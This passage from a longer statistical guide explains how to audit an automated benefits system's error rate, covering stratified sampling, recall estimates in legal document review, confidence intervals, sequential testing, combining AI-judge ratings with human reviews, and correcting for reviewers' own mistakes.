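When every claim has the same chance of selection, only about 100 of the 1,000 sampled claims will be refusals. An agency that wants to know more about refusals can split the frame into parts, called strata, and sample each separately.

Suppose that in a later month, after repairing the scanning fault, the agency samples 600 approvals and 400 refusals. Reviewers and adjudicators find 6 wrong approvals and 20 wrong refusals.

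| | Claims in the month | Claims sampled | Errors in the sample | Claims that each sampled claim represents | Estimated errors in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 90,000 | 600 | 6 | 150 | 900 |
| Refusals | 10,000 | 400 | 20 | 25 | 500 |
| All claims | 100,000 | 1,000 | 26 | | 1,400 |

The estimated error rate is 1,400 out of 100,000, or 1.4%. Dividing the 26 errors by the 1,000 reviews gives an unweighted rate of 2.6%, nearly twice as high, because refusals make up 40% of the sample but only 10% of the claims. The unweighted rate can also create a false trend. If the agency sampled 500 approvals and 500 refusals the next month and the system performed as before, reviewers would find about 5 wrong approvals and 25 wrong refusals. The unweighted rate would rise to 3.0%, while the weighted rate would stay at 1.4%.

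So claims don't all need the same chance of selection, as long as the agency knows each claim's chance and weights the results to match. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) used this principle to compare search methods in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*. They conclude that independent review of such a sample can give unbiased estimates even when the reviewers' judgements are imperfect. This conclusion is most plausible for comparisons between methods, because the same reviewers judge every method. Weighting can't correct the agency's error rate if its reviewers are too strict.

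The agency has to sort claims into strata using facts it knows before the review, such as the machine's decision, the type of benefit or the software version. It can't sort them by how difficult reviewers found them, because it doesn't know how many of the 99,000 unsampled claims would have been difficult.

Stratifying complicates the draw and the calculation. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, which sells document review software, recommend a simple random sample for most reviews in litigation. They would stratify only when there is a specific reason to think the groups differ and the answer for each group matters. The benefits agency has such a reason, because a wrong refusal and a wrong approval harm different people and the system's error rates for the two are far apart.

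### Dividing the reviews between the strata

If the agency only wants the most precise overall error rate from 1,000 reviews, a formula called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the best split. The number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *N* is the number of claims in the stratum and *p* is its error rate. The square root measures how much the claims in a stratum vary. It is zero when all the decisions are right, since one review would then tell the agency as much as a hundred, and highest when half of them are wrong.

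With an error rate of 1%, approvals get 90,000 × 0.0995, or about 8,955. With an error rate of 5%, refusals get 10,000 × 0.218, or about 2,179. Approvals account for about 80.4% of the total, so the agency should review about 804 approvals and 196 refusals.

The table compares the standard error of this split with that of two others. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in the sampling, and the auditor can use it to calculate a confidence interval.

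| Approvals and refusals reviewed | Standard error of the overall error rate | Standard error of the error rate for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100, in proportion to the claims | 0.37 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |
| 804 and 196, Neyman allocation | 0.35 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
| 600 and 400 | 0.38 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |

Neyman allocation gives the most precise overall error rate, but moving about 200 reviews from approvals to refusals loses only 0.03 percentage points of that precision and makes the estimate for refusals much more precise. The auditor should also find about 20 wrong refusals instead of ten, so ten more people get the money they are owed. The auditor would find about two fewer wrong approvals. An agency that cares mainly about the total error rate might keep to the formula, but 600 approvals and 400 refusals looks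 like the better split for one that has to answer to the people it refuses.

The formula also needs the error rates that the sample is meant to estimate. The agency can use last month's rates. A poor guess only makes the estimate less precise, because the weights still correct for the split. But if last month's reviewers found no wrong approvals, the formula would give approvals no reviews, even though they are 90% of the claims. The agency should prevent this by setting a minimum number of reviews for each stratum.

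### The Broiler Chicken order in full

Under Gilbert's order, a party draws a sample from each of three strata once it believes its search is essentially complete. It takes 500 documents from those the search found relevant, 500 from those a person rejected and 2,000 from those the software excluded. If the party didn't use such software, it takes 2,500 from those a person rejected and draws no third sample.

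The lawyer who codes the mixed, unmarked set may have worked on the original search and might remember some of the documents, so the review is blind but not fully independent.

After the lawyer codes the documents, the party gives the other side a recall estimate, a table showing each document's group and coding, and a copy of every relevant document the search missed, except those that are legally privileged. This goes further than most audits by letting the other side judge for itself how much the missed documents matter.

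To estimate recall, the party scales the results from each sample up to the size of its group. Suppose the collection has a million documents, divided as follows.

| | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search found relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| A person rejected | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| The software excluded | 700,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 7,000 |

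Recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number found plus the number missed:

90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 4,000 + 7,000) = 89%.

Weights matter here too, since the raw sample counts would give 450 ÷ 480, or 94%. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. Each relevant document in the software's sample represents 350 in the collection, so finding ten more would lower recall to 86%.

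Keeping the two rejected groups separate shows where the search went wrong. The software missed more relevant documents in total, but the reviewers were less reliable, since 2% of the documents they rejected were relevant, compared with 1% of those the software excluded. The Peanut Farmers order combines the two groups, which is simpler but doesn't show which mistakes were the software's and which were the reviewers'.

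Gilbert treats recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate search, but the parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what the search had found. A party with 89% recall might have to continue if the 30 missed documents in its sample included a revealing memo, while one with 65% might be allowed to stop if its missed documents were all routine. If a substantial number of important documents remain, the party resumes the search and may have to repeat the validation.

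The benefits agency can use the same formula to find the share of ineligible claims that its system refuses. In the strata example, 9,500 of the 10,000 refusals were right, and the system approved another 900 ineligible claims. Recall is therefore 9,500 ÷ 10,400, or 91%.

### Putting blind assessment inside the review

Many litigants use a cheaper check called an elusion test, in which reviewers look only at a sample of the documents that the process set aside. The elusion rate is the share of set-aside documents that are relevant. People often mistake a low elusion rate for high recall. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. Reviewers set aside 900,000 documents, and the elusion rate is 5%. The search missed 45,000 relevant documents, so recall is only 55%.

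Parties that calculate recall from an elusion test also usually assume that every document marked relevant really was. In the million-document example, a party that assumed this and sampled only the documents the software excluded would report recall of 100,000 ÷ 107,000, or 93%, instead of 89%.

Harbison, Grossman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that reviewers doing an elusion test have an incentive to mark as few documents relevant as possible, because each one lowers the reported recall. Reviewers may apply a stricter standard of relevance than they did during the main review, perhaps without realising it.

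Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, trace such problems to a kind of circularity, in which the same reviewers' decisions train the software, determine when the search stops and then measure how well it went. They propose two ways to build blind assessments into the review, so that a party can compare the software's recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. The comparison matters because competent reviewers often disagree about relevance, and even an exhaustive human search would fall well short of 100%. A tool with 73% recall is doing well if people reading everything would have reached 75%.

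If staff at the benefits agency still decide some claims by hand, the agency could do something similar by mixing the sampled claims into their ordinary work throughout the month, without marking them as audit cases. Staff would then have no reason to be stricter or more lenient with them than usual.

Cormack and colleagues illustrate their strategies with an Irish lawsuit over the accounts of a failed insurance company. O'Halloran and colleagues, largely the same team, tested two search tools on 169,000 documents from that case. Ten barristers searched for ten categories of document with each tool. For the blind test, the team grouped the documents by which tool had selected them and how the barristers had coded them. An independent reviewer who didn't know the earlier coding then assessed 400 documents from each of ten groups, plus 1,600 that neither tool had selected.

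The team also ran elusion tests for the commercial tool, once with the original reviewers and once with other reviewers. The table gives the estimated recall for the six categories that had a blind test. Harbison and colleagues report different blind-test figures for the same project.

| Category | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, other reviewers | Blind test, O'Halloran and colleagues | Blind test, Harbison and colleagues |
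|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% | 88% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 25% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% | 43% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

According to figures from O'Halloran and colleagues, the original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall in five of the six categories, by between 16 and 36 percentage points. Using other reviewers didn't solve the problem, since their estimates were higher than the original reviewers' in some categories and far lower in one. For a category that had no blind test, Harbison and colleagues say the definition was so vague that reviewers could justify rejecting practically every document in the elusion sample, which put estimated recall at 98% in one test and 100% in the other.

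The size of the overstatement is much less certain. In category 3 it is 20 points in one paper and one point in the other, and neither paper explains the difference. O'Halloran and colleagues say they followed the Broiler Chicken method, but the formula they print counts relevant documents in the samples and doesn't include the size of each group. If they didn't weight the results by group size, their recall figures could be well off, because samples of 400 came from groups that were probably very different in size. Cormack and Grossman, who co-wrote both papers, also developed the rival tool that performed better, so an independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the exact figures.

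## How many cases to review and what error rate can be claimed

Even a well-drawn sample differs from the whole month by chance. If the agency's true error rate is 2.8%, its 1,000 reviews might turn up 22 errors one month and 34 the next without any change in the system. The agency may need about 300 reviews or several thousand, depending on what it wants to claim. The calculations all assume that the reference decisions are correct, which reviewers can't guarantee.

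### Setting the sample size

To estimate an error rate, the agency chooses a margin of error, *d*, and makes a guess at the rate, *p*. It then needs this many reviews:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. Estimating a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes 3.84 × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,120 reviews, where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many. If the rate turned out to be 6% instead of the guessed 3%, a one-point margin would take about 2,170.

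An agency may instead need to show that the error rate is below a limit, for example because a minister has promised that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong. This takes the fewest reviews when the sample contains no errors. If the true rate were 1%, each randomly chosen decision would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that 300 were all right would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So an agency that finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

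More generally, *n* error-free cases put a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of "below 0.1%" therefore requires about 3,000 error-free cases. This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% risk at each end, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/*n*.

An agency that expects to find some errors can plan a larger sample that allows for them.

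| Errors found | Reviews needed to support "below 1%" | Reviews needed to support "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The agency has to choose its row of the table before it starts. The zero-error plan needs the fewest cases, but it fails most systems that are only moderately better than the limit. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. With 1,050 cases and up to five errors allowed, it would pass 57% of the time.

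Detecting a change usually takes the most reviews, because chance affects both of the samples that the agency compares. To tell a rate of *p*₁ in one period from *p*₂ in another, it needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

reviews in each period. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size if it happens. A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 reviews in each period. With 1,000 a month, the agency would detect that rise only about 45% of the time.

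At the agency's own error rate, a one-point rise is even harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2.8% to 3.8% would take about 5,000 reviews in each month, though 800 would be enough to detect a doubling to 5.6%. Comparing quarters instead of months would give the agency 3,000 reviews in each period, but it would learn of a problem later. An agency that reviews 1,000 claims a month and reports "no significant change" has mostly shown that its error rate didn't change drastically.

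### Why a percentage is the wrong target

These formulas don't include the number of decisions the system made, *N*, which matters only when the sample is a large share of those decisions. In that case, the margin of error is multiplied by √(1 − *n*/*N*). The table gives the margin for a system with an error rate of 2.8%.

| Decisions in the month | Margin with 1,000 reviews | Margin when reviewing 1% |
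|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±0.97 points | ±3.2 points (100 reviews) |
| 100,000 | ±1.02 points | ±1.02 points (1,000 reviews) |
| 1,000,000 | ±1.02 points | ±0.32 points (10,000 reviews) |

A thousand reviews give a small agency nearly the same precision in estimating its error rate as they give a huge one. A rule of "review 1%" gives the small agency an estimate too rough to use, and may make the large one review more cases than it needs to.

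American cervical screening has a rule of this kind. Screeners check each smear for abnormal cells, and federal regulations under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the smears that screeners call negative, choosing some at random and some from patients at high risk. Laboratories must finish rescreening before they report those results, so the rule protects the patients whose smears are chosen. Critics in the profession have objected that it is a weak way to find a poor screener.

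Suppose two screeners each read 5,000 smears a year, of which 250 are abnormal. The good screener misses 10% of the abnormal smears and the poor one misses 30%, so the smears they report as negative include 25 and 75 abnormal ones, respectively. A random 10% sample of those negatives would contain an average of 2.5 missed abnormalities from the good screener and 7.5 from the poor one. If the laboratory investigates anyone with six or more missed abnormalities in the sample, it will wrongly investigate the good screener about 4% of the time and catch the poor one about 76% of the time.

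That is respectable, but it requires a full year of rescreening and a second screener who misses nothing. In more than half of months, the poor screener's rescreened smears would contain no missed abnormalities. For a part-time screener who reads 1,000 smears a year, the 10% sample would contain about 1.5 missed abnormalities if the screener is poor and 0.5 if the screener is good, too small a difference to act on. The laboratory would have to rescreen about half of the part-timer's negatives to learn as much as it does from 10% of the full-timer's.

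### Stock sample sizes

In litigation document review, lawyers most often encounter samples of 385 or 2,400 documents. Both numbers come from the formula for estimating a rate, with *p* set at 50%, the value that requires the largest sample. A sample of 385 then gives a margin of ±5 percentage points, and one of 2,400 gives ±2.

In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack object to describing a sample by its margin of error instead of its size, because this suggests that the margin also applies to recall, whose margin is several times larger. Recall is measured only on the relevant documents, so the irrelevant ones in the sample don't narrow its margin. If 10% of a collection is relevant, a sample of 385 contains about 38 relevant documents, and an estimated recall of 75% has a margin of about ±14 points. If only 1% is relevant, even a sample of 2,400 gives a margin of about ±17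 points. Grossman and Cormack conclude that such samples may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake by quoting its overall margin of one point for a single region. If 50 of its 1,000 sampled claims came from that region, the margin there would be nearly five points on an error rate of about 3%. The stock sample sizes also suit rare errors poorly. At an error rate of 2.8%, a sample of 385 has a margin of ±1.6 points, which is smaller than ±5 but more than half the error rate.

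### Intervals for rare errors

After the review, the agency reports a confidence interval. The textbook interval is the sample's error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Suppose reviewers find two errors in 400 claims, a rate of 0.5%. The standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995 ÷ 400), or 0.35 percentage points, so the interval runs from −0.19% to 1.19%.

A negative error rate is impossible, but cutting the interval off at zero wouldn't fix the method. It assumes that the estimate varies symmetrically around the true rate, which is badly wrong when a sample contains only a few errors. It also calculates the standard error from the sample, so a sample that happens to contain few errors gives an interval that is too narrow. When a sample contains no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If the true rate is 0.5%, about 13% of samples of 400 cases will contain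 no errors. Mainly for this reason, the textbook interval would contain the true rate about 86% of the time instead of 95%.

Two better methods work in reverse, by going through the possible true rates and keeping those that fit the result. The Wilson interval keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the sample's rate, but calculates the standard error from the rate under test and not from the sample. Solving for the two ends gives

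[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is the sample's error rate and *z* is 1.96. The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the bell curve and uses exact probabilities. It leaves out a rate if it would give two or fewer errors less than 2.5% of the time, or two or more errors less than 2.5% of the time.

| Method | 95% interval for 2 errors in 400 |
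|---|---|
| Textbook normal | −0.19% to 1.19% |
| Wilson | 0.14% to 1.80% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.06% to 1.79% |

Under both of the better intervals, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.8%, about 1.5 times the upper limit the textbook method gives. An agency that had promised a rate below 1% couldn't claim success from this sample, even though the error rate in the sample was only 0.5%.

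The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true error rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. It usually does so more often, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval contains the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but sometimes less often. Wilson seems the better choice for a monthly report, and Clopper-Pearson for a promise that somebody may hold the agency to. The choice of interval matters less when there are more errors. For example, with 28 errors in 1,000 cases, the textbook interval is 1.8% to 3.8% and the Wilson interval is 1.9% to 4.0%.

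### The interval for a weighted estimate

In the month when the agency reviewed 600 approvals and 400 refusals, the estimated error rate was 1.4% after weighting. None of the three methods applies directly to this figure, because it combines two samples. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of such an estimate (the square of its standard error). Each stratum contributes

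*W*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *s*²/*n*,

where *W* is its share of all claims, *N* the number of claims in it, *n* the number reviewed and *s*² the variance of the results, which is very nearly *p*(1 − *p*).

Approvals contribute 0.9² × 0.993 × 0.0099 ÷ 600, or 0.0000133, to the variance. Refusals contribute 0.1² × 0.96 × 0.0475 ÷ 400, or 0.0000011. The total is 0.0000144, so the standard error is 0.38 percentage points. The interval is 1.4% ± 0.75 percentage points, or roughly 0.65% to 2.15%. The system probably made between 650 and 2,150 wrong decisions in the whole month.

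Approvals account for 92% of the variance, and the estimate for them rests on just six errors. The simple interval also uses the normal approximation, which is unreliable when errors are rare. The agency can instead calculate a Wilson interval for each stratum, which gives 0.46% to 2.16% for approvals and 3.3% to 7.6% for refusals. It then multiplies the distance from each stratum's estimate to its upper limit by the stratum's share of claims. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two results is the distance from the overall estimate to its upper limit. Doing the same with the lower limits gives an interval of about 0.9% to 2.5%. The simple interval is good enough for following the trend, but its upper limit of 2.2% is too low for the agency to promise as a maximum error rate.

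Choi and colleagues also give a margin that holds for any error rates and any sample size. For this sample it is about ±5 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for a rate near 1%.

### Looking at the results before the end

Reviews come in over several weeks, and a manager will want to see the running total. Looking does no harm unless the result affects when the review stops or which figure the agency reports. In those cases, each look is another chance for the confidence interval to miss the true error rate. If someone calculates an ordinary 95% interval at five evenly spaced points in a large sample, the chance that at least one misses is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%, and it keeps rising towards certainty as the sample and the number of looks grow.

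For example, an agency using the rule of three plans to review 300 claims and pass the system if it finds no errors. It finds one, so it extends the review to 475 claims, where the table allows one error. Either plan alone would wrongly pass a system with a 1% error rate about 5% of the time. Allowing both chances raises the risk to about 7.5%.

Suppose the agency draws a new sample each month and publishes a 95% interval for the error rate. Each interval is valid on its own, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the year's 12 intervals misses the true rate. One unusual month in a year is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

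The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a higher confidence level at each. With five planned looks, the agency could use 99% intervals, which keeps the chance that any of them misses the true value to no more than 5%. If the agency wants to look whenever it likes, it needs a confidence sequence. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a series of intervals, recalculated as cases arrive, with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single point fixed beforehand, whereas the guarantee of a confidence sequence holds even if the agency stops at any moment and for any reason.

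One way to build a confidence sequence is to treat the reviews as a series of bets. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023), a comment on the paper that introduced the method, explains it as the growth of a player's wealth in a game. A gambler who doubts that the error rate is as high as 1% starts with £1 and, before each review, bets that the system's decision will turn out to be right, at odds that are fair if the rate is exactly 1%. If the rate is 1% or more, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20, however many cases are reviewed. So if the gambler reaches £20, the agency can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

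If the gambler stakes everything each time, each right decision multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and 299 in a row bring it to £20, which is the rule of three again. But a single error loses all the money. If the gambler stakes half each time, an error only halves the money, which reaches £20 after 595 cases with no errors, about 735 with one or about 870 with two. The fixed plans need only 300, 475 or 630 cases respectively, but the agency must commit to one of them beforehand. Staking half takes more cases because it lets the agency check the results after every review and carry on after an error.

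To get an interval, the agency repeats the game for every possible error rate, with some gamblers betting that the true rate is lower and others that it is higher. The interval consists of the rates that no gambler has beaten. In practice, software does this and chooses better stakes. The method is worth using when reviews are expensive and the agency might be able to stop early. An agency that reviews 1,000 claims every month regardless gains little from it within the month and can wait until the last review to calculate the interval.

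### Adding a machine judge

A second AI model could check all 100,000 decisions and flag apparent errors. This would be cheap, and the count of flagged decisions would have almost no sampling error, but the count could be badly off because the second model also makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many machine answers with a few human ones so that the machine's bias cancels out.

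The agency draws its random sample of 1,000 claims and reviews them blind as usual, without showing the reviewers the judge's flags. The judge then assesses all 100,000 claims, including the sample. Suppose the sample gives the following results.

| | Reviewers found an error | Reviewers found no error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged the decision | 25 | 9 |
| Judge did not flag it | 7 | 959 |

Reviewers found errors in 32 claims (3.2%), and the judge flagged 34 (3.4%), so the judge overcounted by 0.2 points. Among the other 99,000 claims, the judge flagged 3.0%. Subtracting the overcount gives an estimated error rate of

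3.0% − (3.4% − 3.2%) = 2.8%.

The estimate is lower than the reviewers' 3.2% because the judge flagged a larger share of claims in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample contained more errors than usual by chance. The correction removes the judge's bias on average even if the judge is poor, because a judge that flags too many claims does so both inside and outside a random sample.

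The interval depends on how much judge and reviewers disagree. Its margin is

1.96 × √(*variance of the difference* ÷ 1,000 + *variance of the flags* ÷ 99,000).

The difference is 0 for the 984 claims on which they agree and +1 or −1 for the other 16, so its variance is 0.016. The flags have a variance of 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. The margin of error is ±0.79 percentage points, compared with ±1.09 from the reviewers' results alone. Reviewers working without a judge would need to review about 1,900 claims to get the same margin.

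With a worse judge, this calculation can give a wider interval than the human reviews alone. To avoid this, the agency can multiply the judge's answers by a weight. The weight is zero if the agency ignores the judge and one in the basic method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight and that, with a suitable weight, its variance is no higher than that of the human reviews alone. In the example, the best weight is about 0.7.

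*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the agency has to estimate the best weight from the same small human sample, and that mistakes in this estimate can add more error than the judge removes. For data that follow a bell curve and *n* human labels, the weighted method beats the human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. These thresholds don't carry over directly to rare yes-or-no errors, where 1,000 reviews may contain only 30 informative cases. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow. The agency could avoid this by taking the weight from the previous month's sample.

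### When a judge saves work

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how far machine answers can reduce the number of human labels needed. In the best case, with a well-chosen weight on the machine's answers and far more machine answers than human ones, the proportional reduction is about *R*², the squared correlation between the machine's answers and the true ones. In the worked example *R*² is 0.56, so about 440 human reviews would be enough where 1,000 would otherwise be needed.

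Chen and colleagues tried the method on three medical datasets, and the number of human labels it saved varied widely. To compare the shares of two types of pancreas cell, a study would need 785 labels without a model and 306 with a good one. For average blood pressure, the best model cut the number from 187 to 142. For the share of skin images that show melanoma (1.8%), the number fell only from 1,334 to 1,296, although the model ranked images by risk fairly well.

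The melanoma result is the most relevant to an audit, because errors are rare in both. When nearly all decisions are right, even a low rate of false flags can produce more false flags than true ones. At the agency's error rate of 2.8%, a judge that caught three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct decisions would be right 96% of the time. But more than half of its flags would be false, *R*² would be 0.30, and the agency would still need about 700 human reviews. A judge that never flagged anything would be right 97% of the time but wouldn't reduce the number of human reviews needed.

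Choi and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness. They had eight AI models judge one another's answers to exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model on each of two benchmarks. They used human labels only to measure how often each judge accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones, then used those rates to correct the judge's count of right answers. By an idealised criterion, this method needed fewer human labels than a simple random sample for six of the 56 pairs on the text benchmark and for none on the benchmark with images. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, yet the method would have needed four times as many human labels as checking answers directly.

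This test is harsher on the judge than prediction-powered inference, which also uses the reviewers' own count and can fall back on it if the judge is weak. But the test was also generous, because it left out the cost of running the judge. Once Choi and colleagues included that cost, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than about $0.09 in the best of the six pairs and $21.55 in the worst. A ten-minute review by a benefits officer would probably cost more than most of those thresholds.

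A judge may also share the audited system's mistakes, since Gao and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors. Shared mistakes don't bias the estimate in prediction-powered inference, but they lower *R*², so using the judge saves fewer human reviews.

### The two-stage design

An agency needs to know how many human reviews to plan before it starts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage study. A machine judge first rates every case. People then rate a random sample of the cases, and the investigator sets each case's chance of selection.

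Every case then contributes to the estimate. An unreviewed case contributes the value predicted from the judge's rating. A reviewed case contributes its prediction plus a correction. The correction is the difference between the human answer and the prediction (human answer minus prediction), divided by the case's chance of selection. Suppose the agency reviews one claim in ten, and a certain claim has a predicted 20% chance of error. If nobody reviews the claim, it counts as 0.2 errors. If a reviewer finds an error, the claim counts as 0.2 + (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.1 = 8.2 errors, because its correction also stands in for about nine similar claims that nobody checked.

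Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust, because it works if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. In an audit the selection chances are always right because the agency set them, so poor predictions don't invalidate the result. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends randomised human auditing as the default for the same reason, with a panel of machine judges only as an additional check.

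Kim's formula gives the number of human reviews, *n*, that match the precision of *n*\* reviews without a judge. If every case has the same chance of selection and the judge rates *N* cases, it rearranges to

*n* = (1 − *R*²) ÷ (1/*n*\* − *R*²/*N*).

When *R*² is 0.7, an investigator needs 65 human reviews to match 200 if the judge rates 2,000 cases. If 100 human reviews are available, 400 judge ratings are enough. Adding judge ratings helps less and less, because the number of human reviews needed can never fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), where *n* is the number to be matched, which is 60 here for *n* = 200. Extra ratings from a weak judge hardly help. At an *R*² of 0.1, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed to match 100 from 95 to 92.

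The design can also assign more human reviews to cases where the judge is less reliable. Kim takes two groups of 500 cases, with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Matching the precision of 200 human reviews takes at least 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By the same formula, giving every case an equal chance of review would take about 101. The saving from unequal chances reaches 12.9% when the judge is very good in one group and nearly useless in the other, but it is often only about 2%. With a badly chosen split, the same precision can take 195 reviews, 150 from the first group and 45 from the second.

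Gao and colleagues go further by adjusting each case's chance of human review as results come in. Cases on which human answers are hard to predict are more likely to be selected, but every case keeps some chance. They combined this with a confidence sequence and tested it on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Reaching an interval ten points wide took about 870 human labels on average, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. A plain random sample with its size fixed in advance needs at most 385 labels for a 95% interval of that width, so being able to stop at any time can easily add more labels than the judges save.

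Kim calculated the reduction in reviews from the formula, not from a trial with real reviewers, and achieving it depends on knowing *R*² beforehand. The agency would have to estimate *R*² from a pilot, and a small pilot could be far off when errors are rare. If the agency planned for 0.56 and reviewed 440 claims, but the true value was 0.30, its estimate of the error rate would be only as precise as one from about 630 ordinary reviews, instead of 1,000. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. The reduction is also smaller when the judge can rate few cases beyond those that people review, and it disappears when the judge's ratings don't predict the human ones.

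Cutting the sample from 1,000 to 440 would also reduce each of the 20 reviewers' load from 50 claims a month to 22, which is a reason for caution if the agency uses reviews to keep its staff in practice. An agency that already has the reviewers would probably do better to keep all 1,000 and use the judge to narrow the interval.

Kim assumes that the human ratings are correct and says the method doesn't deal with unreliable raters. Prediction-powered inference has the same limit, because it adjusts the judge's count towards the reviewers' decisions. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of good decisions as errors, the estimate will include those mistakes however good the judge is.

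## Allowing for the reviewers' own mistakes

If the system is fairly accurate, the reviewers' own mistakes can easily outnumber its errors.

Suppose the agency improves its system until only 1% of the system's decisions are wrong. The agency's reviewers get 3% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are independent of the system's. On average, 10,000 reviewed claims would divide as follows.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
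|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 9,603 | 297 |
| Machine wrong | 97 | 3 |

The reviewer and the machine disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 394 claims, or 3.9%. The reviewer is wrong in 297 of these, about three-quarters. An agency that published the disagreement rate as the system's error rate would make that error rate look about four times as high as it is. The disagreements also leave out the three claims that both got wrong, because each claim is a yes-or-no question and both gave the same wrong answer.

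The more accurate the machine is, the larger the share of disagreements that come from reviewers' mistakes. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula epidemiologists use to work out how many of a test's positive results are true. By that formula, the machine is wrong in 25% of the disagreements here. If it got 20% of claims wrong, it would be wrong in 89% of disagreements.

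### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in a few lines. In an audit, a wrong decision by the machine corresponds to the disease, and a reviewer's disagreement corresponds to a positive test.

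Let *α* be the reviewers' catch rate, the chance that they disagree when the machine is wrong. Let *β* be the chance that they agree when it is right. If the machine's error rate is *e*, the disagreement rate *D* is made up of errors caught and false alarms:

*D* = *αe* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *e*).

Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*D* + *β* − 1) ÷ (*α* + *β* − 1).

Reviewers who are right 97% of the time have an *α* and a *β* of 0.97, so the estimate is (0.0394 − 0.03) ÷ 0.94, or 1%, which is correct.

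But the agency has to know how often its reviewers are wrong. The table shows what it would conclude from the same 3.94% disagreement rate under different assumptions about their error rate.

| Assumed reviewer error rate | Estimated machine error rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 1.0% |
| 4% | −0.1% |

Assuming 2% instead of 3% doubles the estimate, and assuming 4% makes it negative. A negative estimate means the assumed accuracy doesn't fit the data. The agency may have misjudged its reviewers or measured their accuracy on a different kind of claim, though in a small sample chance alone can make the estimate negative.

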